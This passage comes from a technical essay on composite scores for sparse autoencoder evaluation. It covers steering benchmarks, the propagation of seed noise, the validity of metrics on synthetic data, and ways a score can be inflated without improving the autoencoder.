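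The result also depends on which strengths the researcher tries. For one way of steering with SAEs, Wu and colleagues list factors from 0.4 to 100, with 10, 20 and 40 as consecutive values. If a latent worked only at factors between 12 and 18, none of the listed factors would work and the latent could score 0. Prompting has no strength to tune, so only the steering methods can gain from trying more values.

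The average score also depends on whether each latent gets its own steering factor. Suppose one latent scores 1.5 at a factor of 2 and 0 elsewhere, and another scores 1.5 at a factor of 8 and 0 elsewhere. They average 1.5 if the factor is chosen for each latent, but at most 0.75 if one factor is used for the whole method. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one factor for all latents, and they choose a factor for each latent in their own test. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose the factor separately for every concept, so by their account the two studies do not differ on this point.

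The number of texts used to choose the strength does differ. Suppose a latent at its best strength produces a text that scores above 0 one time in six. With five texts, the chance that all of them score 0 at this strength is (5/6)⁵, or 40%, and the researcher would have no reason to choose it. Jørgensen and Hansen generate 20 texts at each strength and repeatedly split them into 15 for choosing the strength and five for testing, which lowers the chance to about 6%.

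Other rules separate the choice of strength from the final score. Arad and colleagues count how often a text contains words that the latent promotes, then divide by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds the text. They exclude strengths at which the text repeats those words too often, then choose the strength with the highest quotient. This quotient is also a composite, with its own trade-off between the two quantities. Shafran and Geva set a minimum for average fluency and report effects only up to the highest strength that meets it. Setting a minimum also requires a judgement, but readers can see it directly, and Shafran and Geva show results for three minimums.

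### The AxBench result

Wu and colleagues found that SAEs steered worse than several simpler methods. The table gives average scores over the four layers. The last column gives the possible range for the share of texts with no zero rating. A text scores 0 if any of its ratings is zero and between 1 and 2 otherwise, so this share must lie between half the average score and the average itself.

| Method | How it changes the output | Average score | Texts without a zero |
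|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | a language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| LoReFT | light fine-tuning that edits activations | 0.741 | 37–74% |
| LoRA | light fine-tuning that adds small weight matrices | 0.615 | 31–62% |
| ReFT-r1 | one direction, learned from labelled examples | 0.543 | 27–54% |
| Difference in means | average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 | 12–24% |
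| SAE | direction of the latent with that description | 0.165 | 8–17% |

The large gap between prompting and SAEs does not depend on the value given to the middle grade. At most 17% of the SAE texts received no zero grades, so the SAE average could not exceed 0.33 even if all of those texts had perfect grades. SAEs could overtake prompting only if the middle grade were worth less than about 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 2.

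The gap between SAEs and the difference in means is less secure. If most of the successful SAE texts had middle grades and most of the successful difference-in-means texts had top grades, counting a middle grade as 1.5 could reverse their order. The difference in means also does better when the methods are compared concept by concept, but only moderately, winning 58.7% of the time with ties counted as half.

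### Two replies, and what changed in each

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. A latent's description usually comes from the texts that activate it, but a latent that detects a concept in the input does not always produce that concept in the output. They therefore compute an output score, which takes only one run of the model. They strongly raise the latent's activation on a neutral opening ("In my experience,") and measure how likely the model then is to continue with one of the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most. They drop latents with a low output score.

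Their results are for Gemma-2-9B. The last three rows repeat the figures of Wu and colleagues for comparison.

| Result | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
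| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The SAE score increases about threefold from the first row to the third, but part of this increase comes from the rerun, before any selection. The rerun accounts for 0.102 of the total gain of 0.355 at layer 20 (29%) and 0.247 of 0.330 at layer 31 (75%). The filter multiplies the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they drew different instructions or because a language-model judge is unstable. Averaging the grades before taking the harmonic mean may also have contributed, since for a given set of grades it can raise the score but never lower it. They also used a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), a different rule for choosing the steering strength, and a lower sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random. The published averages do not show how much each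 change contributed.

The rerun makes it hard to compare the filtered SAEs with the other methods in the table. Arad and colleagues conclude that SAEs are the best of the methods that steer through activations at layer 31, with 0.470 against 0.401 for ReFT-r1, but the ReFT-r1 figure comes from the original scoring. The unfiltered SAE score nearly tripled under the new scoring, and ReFT-r1's might have risen too. A fair comparison would require scoring both methods with the same judge, instructions and formula.

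The filter also changes which concepts are averaged, because each concept in this dataset comes with one latent, and removing the latent removes the concept. The filtered SAE score covers the concepts that SAEs handle best, while the scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting cover all 500. Scoring the other methods on the same filtered concepts would show how much of the gain comes from easier concepts.

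Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the latents. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that are active mainly on posts with a given tag. After removing rare tags and latents with a low output score, they kept the 50 best latent-tag matches. They tested these at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, fixing each latent's value instead of adding its direction.

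With tags from several of the forums, SAE steering came close to the LoRA results of Wu and colleagues (0.602 and 0.580 on the same model) but remained below prompting. The researchers tuned the settings on layer 32 and seven forums and held out layer 17 and the other four forums, so the settings were not simply fitted to the test.

The scoring explains much less of the improvement here. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen ran 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions through the same test, and the results were largely consistent with those in AxBench. Their steering method is also unlikely to be the cause, because when Wu and colleagues tried fixing the latent's value, the average score roughly halved, from 0.165 to 0.088.

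Most of the improvement must then come from the latents and the labels, and the researchers ran checks to separate the two. Prompting also improved with the new tags, which suggests that a short tag is easier to steer towards than a long description. But when they kept the Neuronpedia descriptions for both groups, the latents their method had selected still steered better than random ones. This held even without the output score, which added only a modest improvement.

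Selecting latents with labelled data does not always improve steering, though. For each concept, Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the latent that best separated labelled examples. These latents were much better at detecting the concept, with an AUROC of 0.917 instead of 0.695, but slightly worse at steering, with a score of 0.157 instead of 0.165. One difference is that Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on their list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best matches.

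The studies therefore measure different things. The AxBench average estimates how well an SAE steers towards a concept someone else has chosen, using the latent whose description matches it. The two replies show that some latents steer much better than that average, and that a researcher can identify many of them in advance. Identifying them helps a researcher who wants to test whether a latent has the effect its label suggests, but it helps less when the researcher needs a particular concept that the filter has removed.

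Neither reply overturns the result for prompting. The highest SAE average that Arad and colleagues report is 0.546, about half of prompting's 1.075 on the same layer, even though their order of averaging and their choice of concepts both favour the SAE.

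## Carry the measurement error through the formula

Two runs of the same evaluation on the same SAE rarely give the same number, because the evaluation samples texts or latents at random, or trains a probe from a random start. This spread is a component's seed noise, and it carries through the formula into the composite score. If the noise in the composite score is larger than the gap between two SAEs' scores, a rerun may reverse their order, however carefully the designer chose the units and weights.

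### How errors combine

Suppose that two components x₁ and x₂ have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ across reruns, and that their errors are independent. The standard deviation σ_y of the composite score y then follows from these rules:

Weighted sum: σ_y² = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²

Product or quotient: (σ_y / y)² ≈ (σ₁ / x₁)² + (σ₂ / x₂)²

A sum combines absolute errors, while a product or quotient combines relative errors (errors as a share of the value). Both rules add the squares of the errors, so the larger error dominates. For example, errors of 0.01 and 0.05 give an unweighted sum an error of 0.051, and removing the smaller one would only reduce this to 0.05.

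Other formulas need the general rule:

σ_y² ≈ (∂y/∂x₁)²σ₁² + (∂y/∂x₂)²σ₂²

The same derivatives give the exchange rates, so a score that responds strongly to a component also responds strongly to noise in that component. The rules for products and for other formulas are approximations that work well only when errors are small.

### Seed noise on a single SAE

Chanin's audit of SAEBench, published in May 2026, provides the standard deviations for this calculation. He ran each of six evaluations five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, using a new random seed each time. All the spread therefore comes from the evaluations. One of the six is sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each probe on held-out data.

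| Measure | Standard deviation | Mean | Deviation as a share of the mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.001 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.003 | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
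| RAVEL, cause | 0.019 | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.010 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.022 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.021 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column gives the gap that two SAEs, with one run each, must exceed to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The difference between two runs has a variance of 2σ² because both runs contain error. Chanin estimates σ from only five runs, so he uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives a threshold of 2.78 × √2, or about 3.93, standard deviations. If σ were known exactly, the threshold would be 2.77 standard deviations.

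Relative noise is largest where scores are close to zero. TPP has a standard deviation of 0.010 with both 10 and 500 latents, which is 39% of the 10-latent score (0.025) but only 2.8% of the 500-latent score (0.345). Both versions would add the same noise to a sum, but the 10-latent version would add about fourteen times as much relative noise to a product.

Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold for a reliable difference. Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 2.3 standard deviations with three runs and 1.5 with five, not the 1.6 and 1.0 he prints. In SAEScientist-Bench, Kimi K3's score has a standard deviation of 1.87 over three runs. If the other agents vary as much and each published score averages three runs, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.2 points, which is larger than the differences among the top five agents.

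The threshold applies to one comparison chosen in advance. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 28 equally good checkpoints should expect its score to be about two standard deviations above its true value by chance. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again with a new seed removes this bias.

The noise also differs between SAEs. Chanin repeated the reseeding on a narrower Gemma Scope SAE and on SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. His tables show that the standard deviation varies by a factor of more than eight for SCR with 500 latents (0.007 to 0.060) and for TPP with 50 (0.003 to 0.025). He writes that it varies by up to about a factor of two, which is true of SCR with 10 latents but not of these two metrics. A researcher working with another SAE should therefore measure its noise directly.

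Fixing the random seed makes a score repeatable but no more accurate. When Chanin used the same 1,000 latents in every autointerp run, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, which suggests that the choice of latents causes most of the noise. A fixed sample can still be easier or harder to describe than the SAE's other latents, and rerunning the evaluation on the same sample would not reveal this.

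### A precise component combined with a noisy one

Suppose a researcher multiplies autointerp (0.839 ± 0.004) by TPP at 50 latents (0.094 ± 0.021). The product is 0.079, with a relative error of √(0.005² + 0.223²), or about 22%. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.018, and its smallest reliable difference is 0.069.

The next table repeats the calculation for other formulas. The last column shows how much the composite score would rise if autointerp improved from 0.839 to a perfect 1.

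| Formula | Score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference | Rise from perfect autointerp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.467 | 0.011 | 0.042 | 0.081 |
| Product | 0.079 | 0.018 | 0.069 | 0.015 |
| Geometric mean | 0.281 | 0.031 | 0.123 | 0.026 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.169 | 0.034 | 0.133 | 0.003 |

With one run per SAE, no possible improvement in autointerp would reliably show up in the last three scores, so in effect they measure only TPP. The plain mean does better, but it still misses gains that could be detected from autointerp alone. A real autointerp gain of 0.016 is just large enough to detect by itself. It raises the mean by 0.008, about a fifth of the mean's smallest reliable difference of 0.042.

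Rescaling the components does not solve this problem and can make it worse. If a group of SAEs differs on TPP only by seed noise, min-max normalisation stretches that noise to the full 0 to 1 range and gives it as much influence as real differences on another component. Researchers should therefore check that the SAEs differ on a component by more than seed noise before rescaling it.

### Quotients with a small denominator

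A quotient becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero, because a small error then changes the denominator by a large proportion. SCR, which Karvonen and colleagues define as (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base), can have this problem. Let D be the denominator, which is the largest possible improvement in accuracy. If the three accuracies have independent errors of size σ, the general rule gives

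σ_SCR ≈ (σ / D) × √(1 + (1 − SCR)² + SCR²)

The simpler quotient rule would overstate the noise, by 11% when SCR is 0.2 and by 41% when SCR is 1. It assumes that the errors in the numerator and denominator are independent, but both contain A_base.

In the earlier example, the accuracies were 0.60 before the intervention, 0.67 after it and 0.95 for the oracle. SCR is 0.20 and D is 0.35, so an error of 0.01 in each accuracy gives SCR a standard deviation of 0.037. If the biased probe had already been nearly as good as the oracle, with accuracies of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.95, SCR would still be 0.20, but D would be only 0.05 and the standard deviation would be 0.26. If each of these accuracies were off by up to 0.01, the computed SCR could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.60.

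One pair of classes with a small D can make an average SCR much noisier. SAEBench has eight pairs for SCR, such as professors and nurses. If all eight had a D of 0.35 and the errors above, their average SCR would have a standard deviation of 0.013. If one pair had a D of 0.05 instead, the standard deviation would rise to 0.035, and that pair would account for almost 90% of the variance.

Dividing the sum of the eight numerators by the sum of the eight denominators would reduce the standard deviation to 0.015. Smith similarly advises combining the raw results of computer benchmarks before dividing. This method gives less weight to pairs with little room for improvement, so a researcher who wants all pairs to count equally should instead set a minimum D before running the evaluation and drop the pairs below it.

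Loss recovered is also a ratio, but its denominator is usually large under zero ablation. In the earlier invented model, switching from zero to mean ablation reduces the denominator from 10 to 2.5, so the same error in the SAE's prediction loss changes loss recovered by four times as much.

### Errors that cancel

A composite score can also vary less across runs than its components. RAVEL averages a cause score (intended changes that succeed) and an isolation score (other attributes that stay unchanged). In Chanin's five runs, the cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019 and the isolation score 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.013, but it was 0.001.

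The errors must therefore move in opposite directions. Solving for the correlation that would produce such a steady average gives about −0.99. On the narrower Gemma Scope SAE, where the standard deviations are 0.008, 0.011 and 0.003, it is about −0.85. (Chanin's appendix describes "isolation" as the combined score, but the numbers match the definition of Karvonen and colleagues, since 0.706 is the mean of 0.676 and 0.736.)

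This is probably because RAVEL trains a mask to choose which latents to change. A mask that changes more latents tends to succeed more often at changing the target attribute, but also to disturb more of the other attributes. If masks trained with different seeds make this tradeoff differently, the two scores will shift in opposite directions while their average stays almost the same.

This cancellation can be useful. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs, the gaps between them were 2.6 times the noise between checkpoints for the average of the cause and isolation scores, but only 1.0 times for cause alone and 0.7 times for isolation alone. A researcher who cares equally about cause and isolation can therefore learn more from the average than from either score alone.

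But an SAE with a cause score of 0.80 and an isolation score of 0.61 gets the same average as one with 0.61 and 0.80. The average's small error does not mean that either score is precise, and the error is this small only when the two scores have equal weight. If cause counted twice as much as isolation, the standard deviation of the average would rise from 0.001 to about 0.007.

Errors can also rise and fall together, for example when two components use the same sampled texts. The total is then noisier than the rules for independent errors predict. It is safer to compute the composite score separately for each run and take the standard deviation of the results, because this accounts for all the correlations without estimating them.

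### Luck in training

Rerunning an evaluation shows how precisely it scores one trained SAE. Comparing designs also requires knowing how much the score changes when the same design is trained again.

Chanin trained two groups of SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and evaluated them at many checkpoints. The mixed group has four clearly different SAEs, one Matryoshka and one BatchTopK at an L0 of 50 and one of each at 100. The BatchTopK design keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. The Matryoshka group has four variants that differ only in the number of nested sub-dictionaries sampled at each training step, and Chanin trained each variant with three seeds.

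The Matryoshka group makes it possible to divide the variance of each score into three parts. The table shows some of the results.

| Measure | Between variants | Between training seeds | Between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, average | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Autointerp | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
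| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| TPP, 50 latents | 5% | 17% | 78% |

Only the first column reflects the setting that a researcher would be trying to choose. By Chanin's simulation, pure noise would give a share above 5% about one time in five, and above 20% less than once in a thousand. Seven of the 34 scores he examined exceed 20%. (The last column includes some real improvement during training, especially for mean squared error.)

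For sparse probing with one latent, the training seed accounts for about fourteen times as much variance as the SAE variant, and a different variant scores best on each of the three seeds. A composite score that uses this metric could have a small error across reruns and still pick a variant largely by luck. A researcher comparing designs should compute the composite score for several trained SAEs per design and use the spread of those scores as the error.

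This takes a lot of compute, but testing the evaluation alone takes much less. Chanin reran the evaluation on four SAEs with different seeds in about 40 hours on one GPU, or two hours per SAE and seed. Each SAE in the mixed group took about 12 hours to train.

### Precise scores that measure the wrong thing

Averaging more runs does not fix every problem. In the mixed group, TPP and SCR with 50 or more latents both fell during training for all four SAEs. With 10 latents, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin takes this as a clear sign that the metrics are wrong, since training should improve an SAE.

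That conclusion needs more support. A falling score could be correct, because an SAE could get better at reconstruction while getting worse at isolating concepts. Checking this requires SAEs whose quality is known, which Chanin got from SynthSAEBench.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built that benchmark from 16,384 artificial features, each a random direction in 768 dimensions. To generate an activation vector, they choose which features are active (about 34 on average), give each a strength and add them up. Some features are active much more often than others. Many also form hierarchies in which a specific feature (like "golden retriever") can be active only if a general one ("dog") is. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because they assume that real models also have more features than any SAE has latents.

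Two measures compare an SAE with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one and averages how closely their directions match. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects).

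Even when the true features are known, F1 and MCC can rank different SAEs as best. Among the SAEs in Chanin's audit, F1 falls as L0 rises for four of the five designs, while MCC rises slightly or levels off. Any single score for true quality would therefore also need a weight to combine the two.

Chanin adapted sparse probing, TPP and SCR to the artificial data and applied them to 35 trained SAEs. The table gives the rank correlation of each metric with the two measures of true quality. The sparse probing figures are for concepts that combine common features with rare ones that an SAE of this width probably has not learned.

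| Metric | Latents used | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | +0.55 | +0.52 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

With 500 latents, SCR tends to give better SAEs lower scores. With 10 latents, it correlates fairly well with quality among the 35 trained SAEs, but it ranked 11 of them above the perfect oracle that Chanin included, an artificial SAE with the correct directions and activations for the 4,096 most common features. An automated search that maximized SCR could therefore move away from a perfect solution.

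SCR with 500 latents falls as quality rises, and averaging more seeds cannot correct this. Averaging a hundred runs would only make the measurement more precise, reducing its standard deviation from 0.022 to about 0.002.

Adding an invalid component can also make a composite much less valid than its good component alone. Suppose a researcher standardises the scores for sparse probing (16 latents) and SCR (500 latents), then averages them. If the two scores are related only through their links to MCC, the average correlates with MCC at about 0.18, compared with 0.82 for sparse probing alone.

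SCR's relation to quality changes with the number of latents and possibly with the data, so reversing its sign would not be a safe fix. On three variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with MCC at 10 latents ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin considers this range too wide to be chance, but each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs and one seed, so the evidence is weak.

The evidence against TPP is also mixed. Its score falls during training on the real model, but with 500 latents its correlation with MCC is +0.60. However, the correlation is higher (+0.71) when Chanin tests TPP on rare features that the SAEs probably have not learned, so TPP seems to respond to something other than how well an SAE captures individual features.

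A composite score that rewards explained variance can also mislead. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance, but their MCC and F1 fell.

Results on artificial data also depend on how researchers train the SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs generally recovered the true features best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by another group, reports a different order on the same data. With 100 active latents, the match between true and learned directions was 0.825 for TopK and 0.375 for Matryoshka, the lowest score. The two studies used different training settings, L0 values and matching methods, so comparing them doesn't show which design is better.

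Chanin states several limits of the audit. The training results come from one language model, and the mixed group has only one training seed per SAE. Three seeds are the minimum for dividing up the variance in the Matryoshka group, and that group's SAEs may not have finished training. He could not test autointerp or RAVEL on artificial data, because autointerp needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model. He also left out absorption and unlearning. A metric that passes every test could still be wrong on a real model, whose features may not be simple directions as they are in SynthSAEBench.

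An independent replication would also help, since Chanin is a co-author of both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench. For now, the evidence is strong enough to justify leaving SCR and TPP out of a composite score unless the designer can show that these metrics work for the SAEs being scored.

### Whether the components agree

Averaging several metrics is most justified when they rank SAEs similarly, because their separate errors then partly cancel. After removing the noisiest metrics, Chanin found that the average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was +0.44 in the mixed group and +0.08 in the Matryoshka group.

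A rough calculation shows what these figures mean for a composite score. If a researcher averages m standardised metrics with an average correlation of r, and a colleague does the same with m other metrics that are equally correlated with each other and with the first set, the two composite scores have a correlation of

m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If each researcher uses eight metrics, this is 0.86 when r is 0.44, so the two would usually rank the SAEs in a similar order. When r is 0.08, it is only 0.41, and the choice of metrics would often determine which SAE scores highest.

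These correlations are imprecise because each group contains only four SAEs. In the Matryoshka group, for example, the correlation between sparse probing with one latent and with ten was −0.4, but two random rankings of four SAEs would have a correlation of −0.4 or lower 38% of the time. The +0.44 may also overstate the agreement between different kinds of metric, since Chanin's set includes several versions of the same metrics.

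Low agreement between metrics can come from noise or from real trade-offs. If noise is the cause, more seeds will raise the agreement. If the metrics still disagree after that, the SAEs have different strengths, and the weights in the composite score determine how much each strength counts.

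## Try to raise the score without improving the autoencoder

People train and tune SAEs to score well and keep the ones that do, so a composite score affects which SAEs exist as well as how they rank. When people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure (Goodhart's law). The designer of a score should therefore look for the easiest way to raise it and check whether the resulting SAE is any better.

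### The cheapest component

An optimiser (a person or program searching for a higher score) can raise a composite score through any of its components. It will favour the component whose improvement raises the score most after any losses in the other components are counted. In the invented score Q (loss recovered times autointerp, divided by L0), this is usually L0. Cutting L0 raises Q whenever the product of the other two components falls by a smaller proportion. From SAE A to SAE B, L0 falls by 75% and loss recovered by only 19%, so Q more than triples.

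A composite score can also be harder to game than one of its components, as with the harmonic mean in AxBench. But this depends on the formula: the plain average in SAEScientist-Bench leaves a loophole for latents that cannot steer.

A score can rise for the wrong reason without anyone cheating. Someone can knowingly exploit a loophole, but a search over many training settings can also exploit it unnoticed, because it keeps whichever setting scores best. If a researcher searches L0 values from 20 to 640 for the highest Q, the search will probably return 20, or 5 if the range starts there. A best setting at the edge of the search range is a warning sign. A researcher can also make an honest mistake and credit a good score to the SAE's design when it has another cause. Testing the score on deliberately bad SAEs helps with all three problems, while rules against cheating only help with deliberate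 gaming.

### Dividing by L0

The easiest way to inflate Q is to make the SAE extremely sparse. An SAE with an L0 of 1, a loss recovered of 0.5 and an autointerp score of 0.84 would have a Q of 0.5 × 0.84 / 1 = 0.42, more than twelve times B's 0.0336 and forty times A's 0.0104. Even if its loss recovered were only 0.05, its Q would be 0.042, still higher than B's. Q would also stay high if the descriptions were worthless, because always answering "no" gets an autointerp score of 0.71, which gives a Q of 0.355 when loss recovered is 0.5.

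The infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 would have a Q of 0.71, about 21 times B's, even if its descriptions were worthless. Karvonen and colleagues also use this SAE as an example of perfect reconstruction without insight.

Since L0 is an average, it can also fall below 1. In the invented model used to compare ablations, an SAE that always outputs the average activation has a loss recovered of 0.75 with no active latents. If one latent fires on one token in ten, L0 is 0.1 and Q is at least 0.75 × 0.84 / 0.1 = 6.3, assuming the latent does no harm. Q grows without limit as L0 approaches zero.

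One repair is to divide by L0 or 20, whichever is larger, since 20 is the lowest L0 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparisons. The SAE with an L0 of 1 then scores 0.021, below B but still twice as high as A. The SAE with an L0 of 0.1 scores 0.0315, almost as high as B. A second repair, switching to mean ablation, removes the credit for outputting the average activation. With both repairs, the SAE with an L0 of 0.1, which outputs little besides the average, scores close to zero. The SAE with an L0 of 1 scores below zero, because it harms the model's predictions more than the average activation does. Both repairs are needed. With mean ablation but no minimum divisor, a loss recovered of 0.01 at an L0 of 0.1 would give a Q of 0.084, eight times A's score on that baseline.

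### Latents that never fire

Karvonen and colleagues made an honest mistake in interpreting SAEBench's early absorption scores. In December 2024, they reported that standard (ReLU) SAEs had less absorption than the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs, and presented this as a hidden drawback of designs that the field had adopted for their better reconstructions. They then improved how they trained the standard SAEs, and in their March 2025 update, the standard SAEs had the most absorption of all. After some inspection, they attributed the earlier low figures to a high percentage of dead latents, which never activate.

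This explanation is plausible because dead latents cannot absorb anything. The researchers also found that absorption usually gets worse as SAEs get wider, and a mostly dead SAE is effectively narrow. A direct test would be to switch off most latents in a good SAE and measure absorption again.

Other components may not reveal the problem. SAEBench's autointerp test samples 1,000 latents that are not dead, so dead latents don't lower an SAE's autointerp score. Suppose that switching off latents lowers absorption from 0.30 to 0.05 and loss recovered from 0.97 to 0.90, while autointerp stays at 0.84. The plain mean of 1 − absorption, loss recovered and autointerp rises from 0.84 to 0.90, although the SAE now represents less.

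If the composite score Q uses L0 as a fraction of the width, adding enough dead latents to double the width also doubles Q. Researchers can expose this problem by reporting the share of dead latents, and can remove it by counting only live latents in the width.

### SAEs with random parts

A score can also fail less visibly by giving almost full marks to an SAE that has learned much less than it should. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested for this by training SAEs with some parts fixed at or near random values. They used three baselines:

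- Frozen Decoder: every latent has a random direction that never changes, and training adjusts the encoder.
- Frozen Encoder: random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: each direction starts at random and can turn by at most 37 degrees, which keeps its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

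The limit of 0.8 comes from the observation that good reconstruction is easy to reach early in ordinary training. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE already had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, yet most of its directions were still close to their random starting points.

The researchers trained baselines and ordinary SAEs with the same data and settings. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing is the RAVEL score.

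| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

They also ran autointerp once, on 200 latents per SAE. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.88. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. At most 1% of latents were dead, too few to explain these results.

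Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). They take these baseline scores from more than one model. The Frozen Decoder scores 0.69 on sparse probing but only 0.554 on causal editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder scores 0.73 on causal editing but only 0.659 on sparse probing.

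Chanin also cites the study as showing that random baselines match trained SAEs, but the study's tables support a weaker claim. They cover two designs, two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. Trained SAEs are significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Most of the exceptions on causal editing involve the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which is never significantly worse than the trained SAEs there. However, each comparison uses only three seeds, which could be too few to detect a real difference.

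The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with a feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. This baseline can therefore learn partial alignment with features, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have almost no chance of aligning closely with any given one.

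Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the maximum possible similarity with a feature to about 0.3. The causal editing score then falls only from 0.728 to 0.681, and the sparse probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. The finding that a heavily restricted SAE can score well on causal editing therefore holds despite this objection.

Another weakness of causal editing is that an intervention that does nothing scores about 0.5. One of the frozen SAEs on Llama-3-8B collapsed in training, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a sparse probing accuracy of 0.500, which is chance. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B and on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B score only 0.51 to 0.53. The small gaps there between frozen and trained SAEs mainly show that the test could detect little, so they add little to the evidence from layer 12.

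Explained variance separates the trained SAEs from the baselines in all 30 comparisons, but it can't show that an SAE has found the right features. In another experiment, the researchers trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any of its latents.

### What an average makes of these results

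The next table shows what happens when a researcher averages autointerp, sparse probing and causal editing. The last row subtracts 0.5 from each component and doubles the result, because all three tests have a floor near 0.5. (Half of the texts in this autointerp test activate the latent, unlike in SAEBench's version.)

| Average | Fully trained | Baseline | Baseline's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published headline figures, from different baselines | 0.780 | 0.763 | 98% |
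| Soft-Frozen Decoder throughout | 0.780 | 0.756 | 97% |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder, counted from 0.5 | 0.561 | 0.511 | 91% |

The 98% in the first row is for an SAE that nobody trained. The Soft-Frozen Decoder is still close, at 97%. The Frozen Decoder would get at most 92%, or 77% measured from 0.5, even if its autointerp score equalled the trained SAE's.

A gap of 3% is too small to rely on. Given the spread across seeds, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.025, which is as large as the gap. If the errors are independent, the restricted SAE would beat the fully trained one in about one comparison in six, even ignoring any noise in autointerp. Averaging does not help, because the restricted SAE gets most of the points on each component.

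It would help to measure sparse probing accuracy from a baseline above zero. Karvonen and colleagues found that probing raw entries of the activation vector, without an SAE, gives an accuracy of 0.65 on the same layer. Relative to that baseline, the fully trained SAE gains 0.071 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder only 0.009. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate studies and the seed noise is considerable, but it suggests that sparse probing can detect the restriction and that measuring from zero hides its effect.

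### SAEs trained on random language models

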